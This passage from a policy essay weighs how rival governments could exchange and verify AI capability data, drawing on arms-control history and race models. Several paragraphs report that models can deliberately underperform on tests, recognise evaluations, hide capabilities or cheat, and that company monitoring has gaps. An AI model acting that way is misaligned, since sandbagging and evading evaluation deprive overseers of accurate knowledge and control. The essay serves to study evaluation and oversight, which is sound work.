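The data centres would be the easiest to verify because they are large buildings that use a lot of electricity. But counting them would be like counting missile launchers without the warheads. The list of models in use would be the most informative, since a model affects the competition once people work with it. That list, checked against the data centres, is probably the best substitute for a full inventory. If a country declared three models but ran enough chips for thirty, its rival could ask what the other chips were for. There might be an innocent explanation, since serving a popular model to millions of customers also takes many chips.

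Each model on the list could have an identifier, as New START's missiles did. The identifier could be a code produced by a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes if the file changes even slightly. Inspectors could use the code to confirm that the model they were testing was the one on the list, but not to find a model that nobody had listed, which was also the problem with the SS-23s.

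Companies have already let outsiders ask about models in internal use. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents inside their companies by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March, much as a treaty declaration describes forces on a fixed date. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as more promising than testing one model at release. Periodic assessments would suit a data exchange, but all four companies were American and took part voluntarily. An AI declaration is still most likely to mislead because its list is incomplete.

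### Proving that a model cannot do something

A high score is easy to prove. If a government says its model has solved an open problem in mathematics, it can publish the solution. But no document proves that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, and a worried rival most wants assurance about what a model cannot do. American analysts had a similar difficulty in 1960, when they tried to rule out a large Soviet missile force.

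A model may perform below its ability in a test because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, because its developer trained it to do badly, or because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and that they recognise tests more often than the company thinks. New START inspectors did not have this problem when they counted warheads under covers, because counting warheads does not change how many there are.

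METR's work shows that an outside tester can find out a lot about an AI model. In 2025 it used AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. But part of METR's confidence came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

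An outside tester that runs out of hard tasks has to rely more on the figures it is supposed to be checking. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's ability without more hard tasks. When METR assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, that September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) also ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it.

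A careful reader can still catch mistakes in a company's figures. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

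METR's October review of Anthropic's next risk report shows the limits of outside assurance more clearly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

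But Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government would normally see only the public version.

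Anthropic has since given METR much more access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. It also gave them company computers and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This is the closest arrangement to on-site inspection that any AI company has made so far.

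Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that such an arrangement would not work because METR has too few staff, some of whom have close social ties to AI company employees, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

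Gyges is right about the weakness, although treaties did not entirely avoid it. Russia shut out American inspectors in August 2022, but it had to break or suspend a treaty to do so, which gave the United States some information. Checks between rivals face a further difficulty. Under New START, each government sent its own inspectors to the other country. China has little reason to take an American organisation's word about an American company, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials the access it gave METR.

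Testers don't need a developer to give them access to a downloadable model. In October 2026 First Proof tested a system built on Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, on the same ten problems as Astra. All its answers contained major errors, and the reviewers thought it generally less capable than the leading American model of December 2025. This result is better evidence than a declaration because Moonshot did not produce it, but it covers only one released model with one harness. Moonshot might get more out of Kimi K3 than a foreign tester could, and it might have a stronger model it has not released.

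Hardware could in principle fill some of the gaps. Chips might keep tamper-resistant records of how much computing each job used, which inspectors could compare with the declared training runs. A sealed computer might run one country's test on the other's model and report only the score, so that the first country couldn't copy the model and the second couldn't see the questions. Both governments would have to trust the equipment, though, and the model could still underperform on the test.

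Rivals can work on such tools before they agree to exchange anything. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that verification research may be one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation, partly by weighing how much sensitive information each kind of cooperation would expose. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried out ways of measuring each other's nuclear tests. With enough access, a rival could confirm that a declared model reaches its declared score, but not that this score is the best the model can do.

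### How often the figures would need updating

The number of deployed warheads the United States declared under New START fell from 1,688 in September 2013 to 1,585 in March 2014. This was a large change by the treaty's standards, but it was only 6 per cent, so a Russian planner still using the September list in March would not have been far wrong.

AI test scores have changed much faster. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when the test appeared on 11 July 2025. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) puts it at 6.3 per cent a few days later. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent. After the corrections of June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0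 per cent and Claude Fable 5 90.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September.

The best score therefore rose by about 93 percentage points in 14 months, or an average of 40 points every six months. Part of the jump after June probably came from the corrections, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. Even so, an exchange every six months would have missed most of the change as it happened.

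A test score also stops being useful when it nears 100 per cent. Later models may be much better than Astra, but they can gain only 2.4 points on Tier 4. Anthropic wrote in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in its models. The parties would have to replace their tests every year or two and negotiate a new counting rule each time, whereas New START counted warheads in the same way for 15 years. A replacement test can give a very different score, since Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and 3 per cent on the unsolved problems.

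In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) similarly argue that one strong test result is not enough for AI systems that foreign ministries might use, because developers update their models and test questions can leak into training data.

To keep a declared score no more than 10 points out of date, the parties would need to update it about every six weeks, given the average rate on Tier 4. Updating more often would help less than this suggests, because scores jump when a new model arrives, and a company could finish one the day after an exchange. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the report of 14 August assessed the models the company had on 15 July.

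A better arrangement would be a full list every three months, with notifications in between. The most useful notification would be that a model had crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI gave a similar notice on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it had paused parts of Astra's development. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), internal tests had found significant progress in cybersecurity and in coding by AI agents.

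But people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If an invited reviewer with confidential data can disagree with a company about this, rival governments probably will too.

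START I avoided such arguments by tying most notifications to acts, such as starting to dig a silo or moving a missile. The equivalent acts in AI would be starting a training run above an agreed amount of computing, letting staff use a new model for the first time, and releasing it. Each has a date that a company can record and an inspector can look up. A government might report the act within five days, START I's deadline for changes in its data, and send the test scores within a month. By then the model might already have changed, so the report of the act would often be more useful than the scores.

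### When companies hold the data

The Soviet diplomats at the SALT talks did not know how many missiles their country had, but their generals did. The most detailed knowledge about AI is often held inside a company, and perhaps nobody in government has it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much control this gives a company. METR had extensive access to private data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts.

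Anthropic's reason makes sense for a business, but it would apply more strongly to an exchange with China, where some of those other developers are. Governments may not push companies very hard either. Pozniak and Sania point out that states have strategic reasons to conceal how they use and test AI in diplomacy and intelligence, and that the companies that sell it to them have commercial and contractual reasons to say little.

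A government that wanted to declare test results would therefore need a law requiring companies to report to it first, with a shorter deadline than its own. If it had promised to notify its rival within five days, it might give companies two days. It would also need its own experts to check the reports. Otherwise it would be vouching for figures it could not explain, and other countries could mistake a company's clerical error, such as the miscounted survey answer, for a lie by the state.

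It would also need the power to correct what was wrong. When the Soviet Union had too many test launchers under START I, it could destroy 12 of them. A government that found an undeclared model on a company's servers would need the authority to make the company declare, test or stop using it.

Governments can make declarations about privately owned facilities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, they require private chemical plants to report certain production and to admit international inspectors, and they pass the figures to the organisation that sends those inspectors. But the plants report known chemicals in tonnes, and the inspectors can take samples. AI companies would have to report scores whose meaning depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and the companies would know more about that than the governments signing the declaration.

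## Would knowing a rival's AI level steady the race or speed it up?

Even an accurate exchange of AI test results could make the race more dangerous, because a government that learns how close its rival is might work faster and take fewer precautions. The treaty record suggests that disclosure is safer when the two sides are roughly equal or have agreed on ceilings, and when the information does not help the rival too much. Some of these conditions work differently for AI. Economists and political scientists have modeled how rivals in a technology race react to accurate information about each other's progress.

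### A race in which knowing more can be worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. In the version with two countries, each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a country down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

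A country values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The safety a country chooses, up to the limit of 1, depends on what it knows:

- If it knows neither country's capability, it chooses μ/(2*e*).
- If it knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If both countries know both capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead.

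The last formula comes from the leader's need to discourage the trailing country from overtaking. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the trailing country must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the trailing country a reason to overtake.

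Suppose μ is 1.5, enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 1.2. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If it then learns that its rival is at 1.0, it cuts safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. If it learns instead that its rival is at 0.1, it can choose complete safety without losing its lead. The table gives the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities.

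| What each country knows | μ = 1.5, enmity 1 | μ = 1.5, enmity 0.5 | μ = 3, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other and about themselves. Their formulas only partly support this. A government usually has some idea of its own capability, so an exchange would move it from the second row to the third. That move hardly changes the risk in the first column, lowers it slightly in the second and doubles it in the third.

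The doubling happens when capability matters much more than cutting corners. With private information, only a weak country takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. Two strong countries take large risks when information is shared and they are close in capability.

This is nearly the opposite of the missile example, in which two equal states could relax once they knew they were equal. Missiles deter even when the other side has just as many, but in this race the winner takes everything. The model also fixes each country's capability, so the trailing country can respond only by taking fewer precautions, whereas a real government that learned it was far behind could buy more chips. The model's reassuring result for large gaps is therefore less reliable than its worrying result for small ones.

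### How much a small lead is worth

In the model above, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with a probability. If a country's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a country wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20. Cutting corners to gain a small lead is therefore hardly worthwhile when *m* is low, but becomes very tempting as *m* rises.

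In their main example, with strong enmity, shared information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At low values, two countries that learn they are close still have little reason to cut corners, while a country that learns it is far behind may compete less hard. At high values, close rivals cut corners to get ahead, and the added danger outweighs the benefit of a trailing country easing off.

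Emery-Xu and colleagues think a race usually becomes more decisive as it nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

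On this reasoning, rivals should exchange information about their capabilities early and become more careful as the finish approaches. But nobody can measure *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments which expect rapid progress probably also think the race is decisive. In 2023 they warned against hype, because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made that estimate less reassuring, although fast progress does not prove that a small lead is decisive. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 has passed from one company to another within months, and no company has gained a decisive advantage.

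They also test the theory on four historical races, one for each combination of shared or private information with a small or large gap.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| Shared information | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The cases illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it. South Africa assembled its first bomb decades after the superpowers, so it is an odd example of a small gap. The missile gap is a better example, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an honest Soviet declaration might have prevented the race. But the American build-up continued after satellites had shown that the gap did not exist.

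One extension of the model suggests that AI is more dangerous regardless of what the rivals know. If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, as a trailing country's AI could, each country chooses less safety because the other's carelessness can wipe out the benefit of its own precautions.

### When the rivals have promised to hold back

In both models the countries can only race. If they have instead agreed to go slowly, each can use information about the other's AI level to check whether the other has broken the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two companies that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. A disaster becomes possible once the better company's AI gets ahead of safety research.

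If the danger is low enough, both companies race however well they can watch each other. If it is high enough, both can keep to the pace of safety research even when each learns of the other's progress late. For dangers in between, they keep to that pace only if the delay is short. A company that secretly races for a time *L* gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, where *g* is the pace of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If *g* is one half and the companies can hide their work for six months, a company that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development, and cutting the delay to three months would halve that lead.

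Fudenberg and Koh therefore want companies to reveal their internal progress before release, for example through embedded evaluators such as METR. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But their model assumes that each side sees the other's true capability once the delay ends, and no current AI evaluation can guarantee that.

Parity, which the missile treaties treated as an advantage, can make restraint on AI harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an American and Chinese pause in AI development. In its example, a country six months behind that has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. When two countries have the same capability, an agreement holds only if a cheat would need a long lead to gain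 a decisive advantage. Secret AI development might matter a great deal after only a few months, whereas the arsenals under New START were so large that a few hidden warheads would hardly have mattered.

Disclosure would be safer if rivals had agreed on a ceiling for AI levels, because each side would learn whether the other was complying and could respond before a lead became large. Without a ceiling, a government could use a rival's disclosed level only to judge how hard it needs to compete.

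### False leads and real ones

The best argument for disclosure is that governments sometimes race because they wrongly believe they have a serious rival. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Correcting the belief that started a large programme may not be enough to stop it once it is under way.

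Governments are most likely to hold false beliefs about a rival's unreleased AI models, because they cannot test them. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the American and Chinese governments tell each other where their large data centres are and send updates on their internal AI capabilities. The updates would help each government judge whether the other was approaching something catastrophically dangerous, and therefore when both should hold back. American officials could also learn from them about risks that Chinese developers had found first.

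The case against disclosure is that a true figure can be as provocative as a false one. If the United States is ahead, an exchange would confirm it. The trailing state might then hold back, which *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) predicts if that state is weak or only moderately hostile. It might instead cut corners to catch up, or even attack before the leader gained a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to prevent such an attack by showing that it would not abuse its power. A test score cannot show this because it measures ability, not intentions.

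Disclosing a result can also prompt rivals to pursue it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, recounts that OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. An official declaration would be more credible than a rumour, but the episode shows that secrecy does not reliably prevent this response, because the news had already leaked.

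### A safety warning is also news of progress

Ding shows why governments may not avoid these problems even if they exchange only warnings about dangers. A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can warn the people able to protect against it, such as the owners of vulnerable software. But a competitor can read the same warning and infer that the laboratory has made an advance.

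In Ding's invented example, 70 per cent of such findings come from laboratories that have reached an important milestone. The competitor speeds up if it thinks the chance that a laboratory has reached the milestone is above 60 per cent. Laboratories that have reached it have more to lose from a faster competitor, so they report only 18 per cent of their findings, while the others report 28 per cent. A public warning therefore implies a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory has reached the milestone. At exactly 60 per cent, the competitor does equally well whether or not it speeds up, and in the example it speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

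Adding a confidential channel to some of the people who can fix the problem cuts that figure to 8 per cent. The channel also makes the warnings more useful, because laboratories report more of what they find. The chance of an accident falls by 0.16 percentage points with both channels, compared with 0.02 with public warnings alone.

A treaty that required laboratories to publish every finding could make things worse, because the competitor would then see the full 70 per cent and speed up every time. On Ding's figures, each warning lowers the risk of an accident by three percentage points and each decision to speed up raises it by four, a net increase of one point. Since a fifth of evaluations find something dangerous, compulsory publication would raise the overall risk by 0.2 points.

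Ding also finds that voluntary warnings always lower the risk when the laboratory isn't paid to issue them and benefits only by avoiding an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory has no reason to issue a warning that does more harm than good, but a legal duty to warn could force it to.

These numbers are illustrative. The confidential channel works because the competitor cannot see it, but a channel between the US and Chinese governments would deliver the warning to the competitor's government. That government could promise to pass the warning only to the people who need to fix the problem, but the sender could not easily check that it had kept the promise.

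### Is the trade-off milder for superintelligence?

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at almost all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an agreement not to build it would be easier to monitor than most arms control agreements. They borrow Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning that monitoring is safest when inspectors can tell a military technology from civilian ones and when the rest of the country's economy doesn't depend heavily on it. They think that AI in general meets neither condition, but that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would be using its product yet. A government could further limit leaks by keeping the computers that train such a system separate from those that serve its armed forces.

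They also argue that the monitoring need not be perfect, because racing is so dangerous that each country would prefer to hold back if the other did. In their text, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one in nine.

The low figure depends on the assumption that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a race. But Katzke and Futerman assume that falling under a rival's total power is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to 86 per cent.

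They also expect countries to accept more leakage because an agreement would be so valuable. This follows only if the reward for cheating does not also grow. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a state had to detect 62.5 per cent of its rival's attempts to arm quickly. If the value of the agreement and the reward for cheating both become ten times larger, the figure rises to about 74 per cent.

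The claim that a superintelligence project would be distinct from ordinary AI work also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Companies train their strongest models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. A company would probably be using a forerunner of superintelligence in its daily work well before anyone called it that, as Anthropic was already using its unreleased Model 2 by August 2026. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument would weaken if developers could train a model across many sites or with much less computing power.

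Even a list of data centres carries some risk, because it would help a rival choose targets. Katzke and Futerman say a frightened rival might attack data centres to stop a superintelligence project. Satellites would probably find the largest ones anyway, so the list is the least damaging part of the plan, and its trade-off may be fairly mild. The trade-off is much more serious for an exchange of evaluation results, which concern the general-purpose models that Katzke and Futerman think are hard to control.

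### Five things governments could exchange

The table compares five possible exchanges, starting with the most revealing.

| What they exchange | What the rival learns | How it could speed up the race | Closest earlier practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | The size of the gap | Close rivals cut corners, and a trailing one gets a target | START I's data from missile tests |
| Whether any model is above a danger threshold | Which side of one line the other is on | The first crossing reveals a lead | The INF factory sensor that recognised only banned missiles |
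| Testing methods | How the other measures danger | The methods improve the rival's models | The 1988 experiment in measuring nuclear tests |
| Safety findings | A danger and perhaps a remedy | The rival infers an advance | American advice on locks for nuclear weapons |
| Incident notices | That something has gone wrong | A serious incident reveals an ability | The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents |

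Sharing full scores would be most useful for enforcing a limit, but most dangerous if there were no limit to enforce. Governments could share only the scores that a limit refers to, much as the United States and Russia exchanged less missile-test data once New START dropped START I's limit on throw-weight.

A report on a single threshold leaves out a lot. In the example with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, a threshold of 1.3 would let both countries report that they were below it, and neither would learn how close the other was. But a threshold of 1.1 would show which one was ahead. The reports would be reassuring until one country crossed the threshold, possibly just when a small lead had become most valuable. The two governments would therefore need to decide beforehand what to do when that happens, such as pausing while both test their safeguards.

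Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations a riskier subject for cooperation than verification research or common safety procedures. Testing can reveal ways to make models more capable. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest working on less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content. That would be safer, but it would reveal little about the abilities rivals most fear.

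With better tests, each country would also learn more about its own AI. In the race model, this is often the most dangerous thing to learn, since it raises the risk from 25 to 50 per cent in the first column. But in the model, understanding its own AI only gives a country a better idea of its chances. In practice, a developer that does not know its AI can attack computer networks is unlikely to guard against such attacks.

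Safety findings are most useful when they include a remedy. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI remedies are often harder to separate from the product. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for instance, made them both safer and more useful, so a country that shared such a method would strengthen its rival.

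Incident notices reveal the least about overall capability, because each describes one event. Still, a notice that a model had broken into a government system would also show that the model was capable of doing so. Bucknall and colleagues think governments could begin by agreeing what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and whom to tell. The American and Chinese plan for an incident channel has left these questions open.

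Governments would also have to choose when to share results. Thurnherr advises withholding them until a model is released. That suits governments with no limit to enforce, since by then anyone with access to the model could run many of the tests. But it would undermine an agreement to develop AI slowly, because a government that cheated could use the whole period before release to build a lead. Sharing scores early is therefore easiest to justify once the two governments have a limit to check.
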